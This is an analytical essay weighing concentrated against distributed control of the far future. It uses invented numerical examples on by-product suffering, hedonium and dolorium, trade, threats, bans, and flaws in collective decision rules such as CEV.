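Habryka expects by-product suffering to be rare in an advanced civilisation, even under an indifferent ruler. Farmers today raise animals that can suffer because no other kind evolved. He argues that the ideal way to make meat would be to grow fat and muscle cells without a mind, or to use something like a factory. Similarly, the ideal program for any task would do only that task. Suffering probably evolved because it was useful to animals, so a designer starting from scratch would have no reason to include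 it.

The last step is doubtful, because whatever makes pain useful to an animal might also make it useful to any machine that has to learn. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* asks whether engineers could build minds that run on "gradients of bliss", so that a mistake would make them less happy instead of miserable. Its author remains very confused about the question, but thinks it unlikely that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to build such minds.

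Training a robot with painful signals might be cheaper than training it without them. Suppose a robot learns from signals, and stronger signals use more energy. Its owner could send 8, 9 and 10 for bad, average and good work, or −1, 0 and 1. The differences between the signals are the same, but the second set uses less energy. If the robot felt a negative signal as pain, an owner who cared only about cost would still choose the second set. Nobody knows whether such a robot would feel anything.

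Even if the best design did involve suffering, Habryka thinks that minuscule concern about it would lead a ruler to choose a painless one. A commenter replies that this is true only if the painless design takes almost no extra resources and the ruler has no other reason to prefer the painful one. For example, a ruler who loved untouched nature might cover planets with wild animals that starve and eat one another, without wishing any of them harm.

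Habryka also argues that a ruler who was completely indifferent to a kind of being would have no reason to create it. That seems right for beings nobody has a use for, but workers are useful whether or not anyone cares about them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a great future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a world where people own digital beings and can do whatever they like with them, as with software today. They note that even if those beings didn't suffer, their lives might be much worse than they could have been.

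One can roughly estimate the suffering under an indifferent ruler by multiplying three fractions: the share of resources that goes to minds capable of suffering, the share of their time those minds spend suffering, and the intensity of their suffering compared with the worst the same resources could produce. All the numbers below are invented.

| Assumption | Resources | Time | Intensity | Suffering | Break-even weight |
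|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any work needs a feeling mind | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 4.8 |
| Half the resources go to feeling minds | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| Most resources go to minds in frequent, fairly intense pain | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The middle row gives the original example's 0.02 units. In that example, an indifferent ruler is nine times as likely as a malevolent one, so 0.11 units of by-product suffering under an indifferent ruler would add as much to the expected total as the possibility of a malevolent ruler who spent everything on torture. People who find sadistic rulers far-fetched may still have reason to fear concentrated control if they think efficient minds would suffer.

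Happiness under an indifferent ruler is just as hard to estimate. One commenter on Habryka's essay thinks that once automation means rulers no longer need healthy and capable subjects, a ruler with no compassion might let everyone starve, while one with even slight concern for people would make them fantastically wealthy. A small difference in the ruler's attitude could therefore determine whether there is almost no happiness or a great deal.

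### How much good a benevolent ruler would do

A benevolent ruler wants others to live well but may be wrong about what that requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures with a "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half of that value, so it is at least as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. They conclude that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures qualifies.

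A ruler could end poverty and cruelty and still lose most of the value the future could have had. He might think that only pleasant experience matters and fill the universe with machines in constant bliss. If knowledge, friendship and freedom are also part of a good life, he has thrown away nearly everything of value. If he instead builds a world of friends, scholars and artists, and pleasant experience is all that matters, he has wasted most of his resources. The inhabitants of either world might be perfectly content and have no complaint about his choice.

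Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% is worth about 0.48. If a ruler scores 0.8 on all five factors, his world is worth about 0.33. If he scores 0.1 on one of them instead, the value drops to 0.04.

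*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* calls this model a major mistake because its factors never fall below zero, so it leaves out futures of negative value. This is a serious objection to using the model alone to compare rulers, since it can represent a ruler who produces disappointingly little happiness but not one who tortures people. The model is still useful for estimating how much happiness good intentions would produce, as long as another part of the calculation covers suffering.

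How far a benevolent ruler falls short also depends on how value grows with scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. If value rises in proportion to resources, this utopia achieves a tiny fraction of the value possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of that value. How the ruler uses each galaxy also matters, because the best uses of resources may be far better than ordinary good ones. In a survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

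Other moral views limit how much value a future can have, so that a common-sense utopia already achieves most of the possible value. But if such a view limits goods and bads separately, it becomes very sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose that one solar system of flourishing provides more than half the maximum value, and that bads work in the same way. A civilisation spread across every reachable star would then lose more than half its value if a single solar system's worth of it were bad. On this kind of view, the weight on suffering relative to extra happiness rises as happiness grows, because extra happiness counts for less as the total approaches its limit, while the first suffering still counts in full.

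A future that achieves only a small fraction of the best feasible value can still contain a great deal of value. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such futures as barren or hollow, since our own world without any pain might be one of them.

The choice between one ruler and many depends on whether the shortfall is proportionally the same for happiness and suffering. If all the happiness and suffering in the invented example shrank equally, the break-even weight would stay at 3.7. But if only the happiness shrank tenfold, under both arrangements, the break-even weight would fall to about 0.37, and even someone who weighed happiness and suffering equally would reject concentrated control.

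Happiness may be harder to maximise than suffering. Moral theories disagree about what makes a life go as well as possible, but nearly all of them count agony as bad, so a torturer doesn't have to settle any philosophical question first. But he may also fall far short of the most suffering possible, for example if he wants recognisably human victims who plead with him rather than minds designed purely for pain.

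A sole ruler also has nobody to correct his mistakes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether most people with power would both understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. A benevolent ruler has the motivation by definition, but he may lack the understanding. If many people hold power, those with different values might trade so that each gets much of what they want. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists intense concentration of power as one thing that could block such trade.

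### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same to produce

Suppose a benevolent ruler and a malevolent one each devoted all their resources to their aims. How bad the malevolent ruler's world would be, compared with how good the benevolent ruler's would be, depends on how much pain and pleasure the same resources can produce. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, named the two extremes "hedonium" and "dolorium", which are computing hardware that produces the most pleasure and the most pain, respectively, per unit of energy.

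Let *H* be the pleasure that hedonium yields per unit of energy, and *D* the pain that dolorium yields. For two rulers with equal energy supplies,

worst / best = (share of energy spent on pain × *D*) / (share spent on pleasure × *H*).

The invented example set this ratio at 1. If pain took half as many resources to produce as pleasure, the malevolent ruler would cause 2 units of suffering instead of 1, and the break-even weight would fall from 3.7 to about 1.6. If pain took twice as many resources, the break-even weight would rise to about 10.

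Shulman expects by default that *H* and *D* are equal. Pain and pleasure both seem to involve access to conscious reflection and connections to memory and decision-making, so they should make similar demands on the hardware. He thinks his evolutionary explanation of why animals' pains can exceed their pleasures doesn't apply here, because the makers of designed minds would set pleasure or pain to its maximum.

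If he is right, the future looks good to someone who weighs pleasure and pain equally, as long as rulers are somewhat more likely to make hedonium than dolorium. He thinks even weak benevolence might be enough. He also thinks computers built for other tasks would matter orders of magnitude less. If that means a factor of at least a thousand, an indifferent ruler who made neither substance could cause at most about 0.001 units of suffering, far below the 0.02 in the example.

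The writer Gwern objected in the comments that many more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states may be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Stimulating some nerves is enough to cause horrific pain, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage and that artificial minds need not have that link. Gwern answered that this might be true of minds sealed off from the world, but not of minds that receive true information about it. Satisfying those minds requires putting the world itself in good order, which takes a lot of resources.

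Gwern's distinction could matter a great deal for a benevolent ruler. A ruler who wants people to take pleasure in real friendships and achievements has to provide them. A torturer who is content to wreck things has an easier job. But a ruler who doesn't mind whether happiness comes from anything real could avoid the extra work.

Knutsson, who doubts that happiness and suffering share a scale, compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. He also notes that Shulman's rates leave out the resources needed to design and build the hardware. Dolorium could be easier to invent than hedonium even if both ran equally efficiently. Equal totals per unit of energy would not imply equal intensity, because the hardware might produce many mild pleasures or a few extreme pains. Someone who thinks that only extreme suffering deserves extra weight would need to know how intense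 the suffering is.

There may also be no pleasure that corresponds to the worst pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes an Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If that is correct, no engineering could make hedonium better than perfect contentment, and it makes little sense to call the best pleasure as intense as the worst suffering. People who report ecstasies far beyond contentment will find this hard to accept.

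*H* and *D* measure what a given amount of energy could yield, but someone must also want the result. One commenter on Shulman's post expects hedonium and dolorium to increase together, because when powerful groups want to create happiness, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to create agony. Neither is much use to anyone if nobody powerful cares about them. A sole ruler with no rivals left would face no such threats.

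## What distributed control changes

People who share power can trade with one another, forbid one another's cruelties, make threats and go to war, while a sole ruler has no equals to do these things with. To find out how much these interactions matter, we can start from a case without them, in which one ruler and many rulers do equally well on average, however much weight we give to suffering.

### A ruler drawn at random

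Suppose that *N* people could either hold equal shares of all resources or enter a lottery that gives everything to one of them. With all the resources, person 1 would produce h_1 units of happiness and s_1 of suffering, person 2 would produce h_2 and s_2, and so on. Suppose also that the happiness and suffering each person produces are proportional to their resources, so a person with one *N*th of the resources produces one *N*th as much of each. Finally, suppose that people with equal shares leave one another alone.

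Under equal shares, total suffering is

s_D = s_1/*N* + s_2/*N* + … + s_*N*/*N*.

In the lottery, each person has a 1/*N* chance of ruling, so expected suffering is

s_C = (1/*N*) × s_1 + (1/*N*) × s_2 + … + (1/*N*) × s_*N*.

The two sums for suffering are equal, and so are the two sums for happiness. The advantage of concentrated control, (h_C − h_D) − *w* × (s_C − s_D), is therefore 0 whatever the weight *w* on suffering.

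In a simple example, two of 100 people are malevolent and would spend everything they had on torture, while the other 98 cause no suffering. One unit of suffering is still the amount that a malevolent ruler would cause with all the world's resources. If everyone has an equal share of those resources, the two malevolent people cause 0.01 units each, or 0.02 in total. A ruler drawn at random has a 2% chance of causing 1 unit, so the expected suffering is also 0.02 units.

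The lottery has a 98% chance of producing no torture and a 2% chance of producing only torture, whereas equal shares guarantee that torture takes up 2% of all resources. Someone who most wants to avoid a wholly horrific future would choose equal shares, while someone who most wants to avoid any torture at all would choose the lottery. The two options are equal in plain expected value, because concentrating control widens the range of outcomes without changing the average.

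Expected value can differ only if one of the assumptions fails. The ruler may not be a random draw. If malevolent people are about 2.6 times as likely as others to win sole power, the chance of a malevolent ruler rises from 2% to 5%. Sole power may also change whoever holds it, perhaps for the better. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that complete security, with a loyal superintelligent AI to supply the truth on request, would bring out the good in most people. It still puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1–10%. If "very bad" meant a future of torture, the expected suffering under one ruler would be between half and five times that under the 100 equal holders.

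The lottery would also be harmless if everyone came to want the same things after enough reflection, since the winner's identity wouldn't matter. MacAskill has been surprised by how many people think, for this reason, that a world under one ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future. He and Moorhouse argue against the idea in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People agree today about health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not survive once everyone has plenty of both. Small differences in values may also grow with reflection, just as two people walking in slightly different directions end up far apart. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them too strange to act on, and if there are none, there is no reason to expect different people's reflections to converge.

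### When value is not proportional to power

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a small group of power-holders is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views. In the comments on Forethought's summary of the essay in August 2025, a reader called OscarD agreed that this counts against concentration but thought the reason incomplete. If the group is a random sample, a small one is more likely to contain nobody with good values, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people. With a single ruler, the proportion is either 0% or 100%.

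OscarD concluded that the extra variance does harm only if value is a concave function of the share of power in good hands, meaning that each further bit of power adds less value than the last. Control of 10% would then be less than ten times as good as control of 1%. MacAskill replied that he and Moorhouse had intended this argument.

Suppose a quarter of people have good values, and happiness equals the square root of the share of power those people hold. If everyone has equal power, the result is 0.5 units of happiness. If one randomly chosen person rules, there is a one-in-four chance of 1 unit, so the expected happiness is 0.25 units. Power could have diminishing returns like this if people with good values first used it where it did the most good.

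Moorhouse cautioned that views on which extra good counts for less and less tend to be more sensitive to bad things, and that there may be particular ways to cause a lot of harm. The expected harm might then grow with the number of power-holders, much as the good does.

To add this caveat to the same example, we can make suffering the square root of the malevolent share of power. If 2 of the 100 people are malevolent, equal shares then produce 0.14 units of suffering, compared with an expected 0.02 under a random ruler. Sharing power adds 0.25 units of happiness and 0.12 of suffering, so it is better only if suffering gets less than about twice the weight of happiness. Concavity in the good therefore isn't enough to favour distributed control, because the result also depends on how much harm a malevolent person can do with a small share of power.

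Moorhouse also suggested, without having thought it through, that sharing power among more people might be valuable even if value rises in direct proportion to power, because each person would have more potential trading partners.

### Trade

A rich collector can acquire most of the surviving Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait while owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have his money. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people who care about the good could do something similar with the future. Suppose most people want a pleasant and recognisably human society, and a few want as much wellbeing as possible. Each group could get nearly everything it wanted if the majority had the Milky Way and the few had all the other galaxies within reach.

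Trade can also reduce suffering. Suppose 45 of the 100 holders are indifferent to suffering and run their industries on minds in pain because a painless design would cost 1% more. One compassionate holder could pay the difference for all 45 with less than half of her share. If one indifferent ruler owned everything, a compassionate person would have nothing to offer him in trade.

These bargains are easiest when people want different things, and much harder when everyone wants as many resources as possible for some specific purpose. A person who values bliss and a person who values wisdom might agree to create beings who have both. But if each has a very precise idea of the best kind of mind, a compromise may be hardly better for either than using their own resources separately. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two such people, with a galaxy each, can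 at most double what they get, by finding a use for both galaxies that each considers almost perfect.

The same essay describes a way for large numbers of people to gain much more. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. In Forethought's example, the world has $100 trillion to spend, and people care first about their own basic needs, then about private projects such as simulations of themselves, and very slightly about new civilisations full of flourishing and joy.

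| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Flourishing civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person in the example values a dollar spent on a private project 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. An agreement for everyone to contribute is therefore worthwhile only if at least 5 billion people take part. Taxes could enforce it, but if it is purely voluntary, each person is tempted to let the others pay.

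Forethought admits that the result depends on people's preferences. Someone who always gives a fixed fraction of their income to good causes wouldn't give more because each dollar did more good. A ruler might also get the benefit of coordination without partners on Earth, if he treated his choice as evidence of what similar decision-makers elsewhere in a vast universe would choose. The shared goal might also be terrible, since if billions of people each mildly wanted wrongdoers to suffer, they could fund a hell by the same arithmetic.

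MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from below 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%, largely because of the potential for trade. He excludes risks of vast suffering from the estimate and calls this "a big caveat". The estimate is therefore a guide to how much happiness to expect, but not much of a guide to the suffering that *w* multiplies.

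### How many people should share power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines how many power-holders would give the best chance of a near-best future. Its main model has three types of power-holder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as many resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers", the great majority, care about the Milky Way and very little about anywhere else. When galaxies are auctioned, easygoers bid up the price of the nearby ones and leave the rest cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide nearly everything between them. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B* / (*R* + *B*) of its potential value.

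Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A ruler drawn at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva, and each additional power-holder adds another chance to include one. Once the group is almost certain to contain a bodhisattva or a rival, the expected fraction levels off at one half.

The model can also include "destroyers". A single destroyer would reduce the value of everything to zero, for example by starting a frantic race through space that wasted most of its resources. The table shows what happens if one person in a million is a destroyer.

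| Power-holders | Expected value without destroyers | Chance of at least one destroyer | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 63% | 0.18 |

Nobody knows how common these types are. Forethought estimates that between one in four and one in a million people are bodhisattvas, and its "wild guess" for destroyers is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. It concludes that the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and a million, or about 10,000 if the model includes destroyers. All of this assumes that power-holders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought suspects that the best number is actually higher, partly because the model leaves out unfairness and the bad character of people who seize power.

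The worst outcome in the model is worth zero, so the model can't represent a power-holder who fills the future with suffering. Suppose we change the model so that a destroyer causes 1 unit of suffering and leaves no happiness. Going from one random ruler to 10,000 power-holders then adds 0.43 units of happiness and 0.01 of suffering, so sharing power is better at any weight on suffering below about 43. Going from one ruler to a million power-holders adds 0.18 units of happiness and 0.63 of suffering, so sharing power is worse at any weight above about 0.3.

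These figures are based on the assumption that one person could ruin everything without the others intervening. Forethought thinks this is unlikely because the others could probably foresee the danger. For instance, they might refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they could verify.

### Bans

In the example with two malevolent people among 100, an enforced ban on torture would cut suffering from 0.02 units to nearly 0. The other 98 together have 49 times the pair's resources to enforce it with. Nobody could enforce such a ban on a malevolent sole ruler, and this is probably the strongest consequentialist argument for sharing power.

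The argument works only if most power-holders care enough to stop the torture and have some way to detect it. A treaty that gave everyone absolute sovereignty over their own galaxies would leave the malevolent pair free to torture, and suffering would stay at 0.02. Distributed control therefore needs at least one law that overrides each holder's sovereignty.

A majority that can ban things might also ban good ones. Forethought compares this to today's laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which on a hedonist view arguably prohibit some of the best experiences people can buy. If a council prevented 0.02 units of suffering but also banned pleasures worth 0.05 units of happiness, it would be worth having only if suffering counted more than 2.5 times as much as happiness.

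John (2025), in *Deep democracy*, favours decision procedures that respond to everyone's values, so that a 51% majority can't simply get its way. Someone who valued something very strange would still see it have some place in the future. That would protect the minority whose pleasures the council wants to ban, but also the torturer. To protect the minority and stop the torturer, a society would have to treat wishes that require a victim differently from wishes that don't.

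### Threats

Someone who doesn't enjoy cruelty may still use it as a threat. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

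The more weight people put on suffering, the more they would give up to prevent it, which makes them attractive targets for extortion. They may also be less willing to make threats themselves. They could therefore lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

Shared power could be worse than a single ruler if power-holders carry out threats. Suppose a selected ruler has a 5% chance of being malevolent, which makes expected suffering under concentrated control 0.05 units. Let *t* be the share of all resources that power-holders spend on carrying out threats, and suppose this spending causes as much suffering per unit of resources as a torturer would.

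- If the two malevolent people also torture freely, total suffering is 0.02 + *t*, which exceeds 0.05 when *t* is above 3%.
- If a ban stops torture for pleasure but fails to stop threats, total suffering is *t*, which exceeds 0.05 when *t* is above 5%.

Power-holders could reach the 5% limit by committing a fifth of all resources to threats and carrying out a quarter of them. If threats produced half as much suffering per unit of resources, the two limits would double from 3% and 5% to 6% and 10%.

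It is hard to say whether such shares are realistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied threats in depth, and they say little has been published because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. They also doubt that people with different values would necessarily agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats. But a threat is worth making only if the victim might give in, and carrying it out leaves the person who made it worse off. Power-holders who always refused to give in might therefore face few threats, or they might suffer terribly if someone carried out a threat anyway.

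If a small but meaningful share of resources went into carrying out threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future would be likely on only one type of moral view. On that view there is a limit to how good the future can be, goods and bads go into a single total, and bads don't weigh much more heavily than goods. For someone who gives suffering a high weight, the threats would cancel out much of the good in the future or make the future worse than nothing. If people could prevent threats, those who weigh bads heavily could be nearly as optimistic as people with other views.

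### War and competition

Rivals may destroy value even if none of them wants suffering. If people race to claim distant galaxies, each may burn extra resources for speed because a slower traveller would find everything taken. The race would waste resources that might have supported happy lives, but it would also leave fewer for cruelty. If it halved both the happiness and the suffering under distributed control in the original invented example, the break-even weight would rise from 3.7 to about 7.

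War is worse because it adds suffering as well as destroying happiness. Power-holders might hurt prisoners to break an enemy's will, or build soldiers that feel pain because pain makes them careful. Even those who hate cruelty might do this if they expected to lose otherwise.

Long competition could also leave no one in control of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that evolutionary forces might shape it more than deliberate choices do, with most resources going to whoever expands fastest. Even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view, they could still fail to bring about what they wanted. A sole ruler would avoid this, and so would a group of power-holders who could make and enforce agreements.

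### Power shared among a few autocrats

The benefits of sharing power all depend on who shares it. Suppose five autocrats divide the world equally, and each came to power by a route that gives a ruler a 5% chance of being malevolent. If they leave one another alone, expected suffering is 5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.05 units, the same as under one ruler who rose the same way. If their characters are independent, the chance that at least one is malevolent rises from 5% to about 23%, but each malevolent autocrat would control only a fifth of the world.

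The five could agree to ban torture, but autocrats who have just divided the world may care more about a promise not to interfere in each other's territory. Such a promise would remove the main protection that shared power offers. An agreement among five people to fund moral public goods would also be worthwhile only if each valued a dollar spent on them at least a fifth as much as a dollar spent on a private project.

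The autocrats may also be more alike than people chosen at random. Forethought expects small groups that seize power to be close-knit and have similar backgrounds, as the employees of one AI company would. If all five are callous for the same reasons, dividing the world among them is almost the same as giving it to one of them.

Even a few real rivals might improve one another's judgement. A dictator may live among people who depend on him and are afraid to argue, but an equal can tell him he is wrong. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from moving from one power-holder to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to one another. Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who champions a rare but important moral insight, and Forethought expects this benefit to continue up to about 10,000 people.

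Both benefits depend on honest argument continuing to work. A commenter on *How to make the future better* fears that, even if nobody concentrated power, AI-optimised persuasion would replace human debate and break whatever has allowed people to make moral progress. The commenter thinks decentralisation has apparently helped moral progress in the past but may not in the future, and that a sufficiently wise ruler could set up new ways to make such progress.

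### Decision rules that reward cruelty

Even if billions of people share power equally, the way they make decisions can favour those who want to hurt others. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found this flaw in a design for an AI that would act on behalf of all humankind. The design develops Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition. Each person has a delegate who represents what that person would want on reflection, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must bargain as if someone will draw one vote at random and carry it out, although nobody will.

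The imaginary draw is meant to make the majority take minorities seriously, but it also lets people who want to do harm extract concessions. Suppose that two of 100 people are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. If they vote for this, the other delegates must act as if there were a 2% chance of 1 unit of suffering, an expected 0.02 units. To avoid that, they would accept up to about 0.02 units of suffering for certain. If the fanatics would settle for 0.01 units for certain, both sides gain from a bargain between 0.01 and 0.02 units. The others will concede more to someone who wants to do more harm, so a person who wanted only to make everyone mildly uncomfortable could extract very little.

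Yudkowsky agreed that the random draw gives far too much power to people who truly want to frustrate others, rather than only pretend to in order to bargain. A reader quotes his note on the proposal under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*.

In this example, the worst bargain the others would accept contains about as much suffering as a random ruler would cause on average, so Cederborg's objection doesn't show that shared power is worse than a single ruler. It does show that a bad decision rule can remove the protection a ban would give, and turn a 2% chance of horror into a certainty of something milder but still terrible.

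Simple majority rule removes the fanatics' advantage, but Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, points out that if 51% of people agree on everything and would slightly prefer the other 49% to suffer, the majority can have the minority tortured. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority with so weak a preference, but an AI powerful enough to carry out the decision without resistance would remove that risk.

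Adding up everyone's preferences can also let one person overrule everyone else. To stop people from gaining influence by claiming stronger feelings, a designer might rescale each person's scores so that everyone's have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all the others equally bad. With *n* possible outcomes, rescaling to a variance of 1 puts Bob's favourite about √*n* points above everything else. If there are 10²² outcomes, that is 100 billion points. Suppose 8 billion other people each give half the outcomes +1 and the other half −1. Even if they all give Bob's favourite −1 and the same alternative +1, they put his favourite only 16 billion points behind, so Bob wins.

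Another possible safeguard is to allow only actions that make nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that among billions of people, someone will object to any action, including doing nothing. For example, a zealot who is outraged when sinners go unpunished would veto every plan that spares them, while the sinners would veto any plan that punishes them.

He suggests giving each person special influence over preferences about them. The AI should count someone's wish about Steve only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten Steve with torture, and he would have no reason to make concessions to them. But the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. Unless it also covers animals and newly created minds, a malevolent person could look for victims among them.

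### Suffering that majorities neglect

Two malevolent people in 100 may cause much less suffering than the other 98 do through indifference. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but that the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can do none of these things. Digital minds might be even less able to resist, because their makers could design them never to complain.

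This neglect is part of s_D, the suffering to expect under distributed control. If each of the 98 used a twentieth of their resources in ways that caused as much suffering as torture, together they would add 0.049 units. Even with a perfectly enforced ban on torture for pleasure, shared power would then lead to about as much expected suffering as a selected ruler who had a 5% chance of being malevolent and caused no suffering through neglect.

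## Which assumptions change the verdict

In the invented example, distributed control becomes better than concentrated control once the weight on suffering exceeds 3.7. Changing a single input can move that threshold close to zero, or eliminate it by making one arrangement better at every weight.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others fixed, except that when the chance of a benevolent or malevolent ruler changes, the chance of an indifferent ruler makes up the difference. The last two columns show the expected value of concentrated control minus that of distributed control, so a positive number favours concentrated control.

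| Change to the original example | Break-even weight | Ruler's advantage at a weight of 1 | Ruler's advantage at a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| Chance of a malevolent ruler is 10%, not 5% | 1.6 | 0.05 | −0.74 |
| Chance of a malevolent ruler is 1% | None: concentrated control always better | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a benevolent ruler is 30%, not 50% | None: distributed control always better | −0.08 | −0.47 |
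| A malevolent ruler causes 10 units of suffering, not 1 | 0.3 | −0.34 | −4.75 |
| Distributed control brings 0.05 units of suffering, not 0.02 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Distributed control brings 0.06 units of suffering | None: concentrated control always better | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Distributed control brings 0.5 units of happiness, not 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.01 | −0.35 |

If the chance that the ruler is benevolent is cut to 30%, shared power is better no matter how much weight suffering gets. Expected happiness under the ruler falls to 0.365 units, less than the 0.4 under shared power, and the ruler's world still contains more suffering. The same is true whenever the chance of benevolence is below about 34%.

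The break-even weight is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because it is the extra happiness under the ruler divided by the extra suffering. In the original example, the ruler brings 0.145 more units of happiness and only 0.039 more units of suffering. Raising the suffering under shared power to 0.05 units shrinks the difference in suffering to 0.009, and the break-even weight rises to 16. At 0.058 units, it would be 145. At 0.059, suffering is equal in both worlds, so there is no break-even weight, and at 0.06 the ruler's world contains less suffering than the alternative.

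No forecaster could tell 0.058 units from 0.06, but the choice between them makes little difference to the result. At a weight of 10, the ruler's advantage is 0.135 in one case and 0.155 in the other. An enormous break-even weight therefore means that the two arrangements contain almost the same amount of suffering, so even a very large weight barely changes the comparison. It doesn't mean that the case for the ruler is enormously strong.

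Some inputs, such as the chance of a malevolent ruler and the suffering one would cause, matter mainly in combination. A 1% chance of a ruler who would cause 10 units of suffering gives a break-even weight of about 1.7, nearly the same as a 10% chance of one who would cause 1 unit. Debating how rare such rulers are may therefore bring people no closer to a verdict unless they also discuss how much suffering one would cause.

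Other inputs tend to rise and fall together, which a table of single changes can't show. Suppose efficient digital workers turn out to suffer. If this raised suffering only under an indifferent ruler, from 0.02 units to 0.1, the break-even weight would fall to 1.9. But people who share power would probably use the same workers. If suffering under distributed control also rose to 0.1 units, concentrated control would be better at every weight, because half the time the ruler would be benevolent and do without such workers. The discovery would count against concentrated control only if people who shared power were considerably better than an indifferent ruler at preventing this suffering.

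### How large a risk of malevolence is tolerable

Few people have a settled weight on suffering but no idea what rulers are like, or the reverse. It is often more natural to start with a weight and ask how likely a malevolent ruler would have to be for shared power to be the better choice.

Keep the chance of a benevolent ruler at 0.5 and let *m* be the chance of a malevolent one, so that the chance of an indifferent one is 0.5 − *m*. Expected happiness under concentrated control is then 0.55 − 0.1*m*, and expected suffering is 0.01 + 0.98*m*. Setting the value of concentrated control equal to that of distributed control gives

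0.55 − 0.1*m* − *w* × (0.01 + 0.98*m*) = 0.4 − 0.02*w*,

which rearranges to

*m* = (0.15 + 0.01*w*) / (0.1 + 0.98*w*).

| Weight on suffering | Highest tolerable chance of a malevolent ruler |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.2% |
| Any weight, however large | 1.0% |

People's guesses about rulers fall in the range where the weight on suffering matters. Habryka's 3% for Putin would be tolerable to anyone whose weight is below about 7.6, while the LessWrong commenter's 10% would be tolerable only below about 1.6. The guesses use different definitions of malevolence, which explains part of the gap. But someone with a weight of 5 would tolerate 3% and not 10%, so they would still have to decide which definition fits a ruler who causes a full unit of suffering.

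The limit never falls below about 1%, because shared power also brings suffering, 0.02 units in the example. A ruler who was certain not to be malevolent would bring an expected 0.01 units, because there is an even chance that the ruler would be indifferent. A malevolent ruler causes 1 unit, so a chance of about 1% adds another 0.01 units and brings the expected suffering level with that under shared power.

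If people who shared power could prevent suffering entirely, this allowance would disappear. At a weight of 10, the limit on the chance of a malevolent ruler would be 0.5% instead of 2.5%. Above a weight of 15, even a ruler with no chance of being malevolent would be worse than shared power, because an indifferent ruler causes suffering as a by-product.

The limit also depends on how much suffering a malevolent ruler would cause. If the ruler would cause 10 units instead of 1, a person who weighed suffering and happiness equally could accept at most a 1.6% chance of getting such a ruler.

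### Doubt about the weight itself

Many people aren't sure how much weight suffering deserves. Someone might find the arguments for a weight of 1 and a weight of 10 equally convincing. She should prefer the ruler at a weight of 1 and shared power at a weight of 10.

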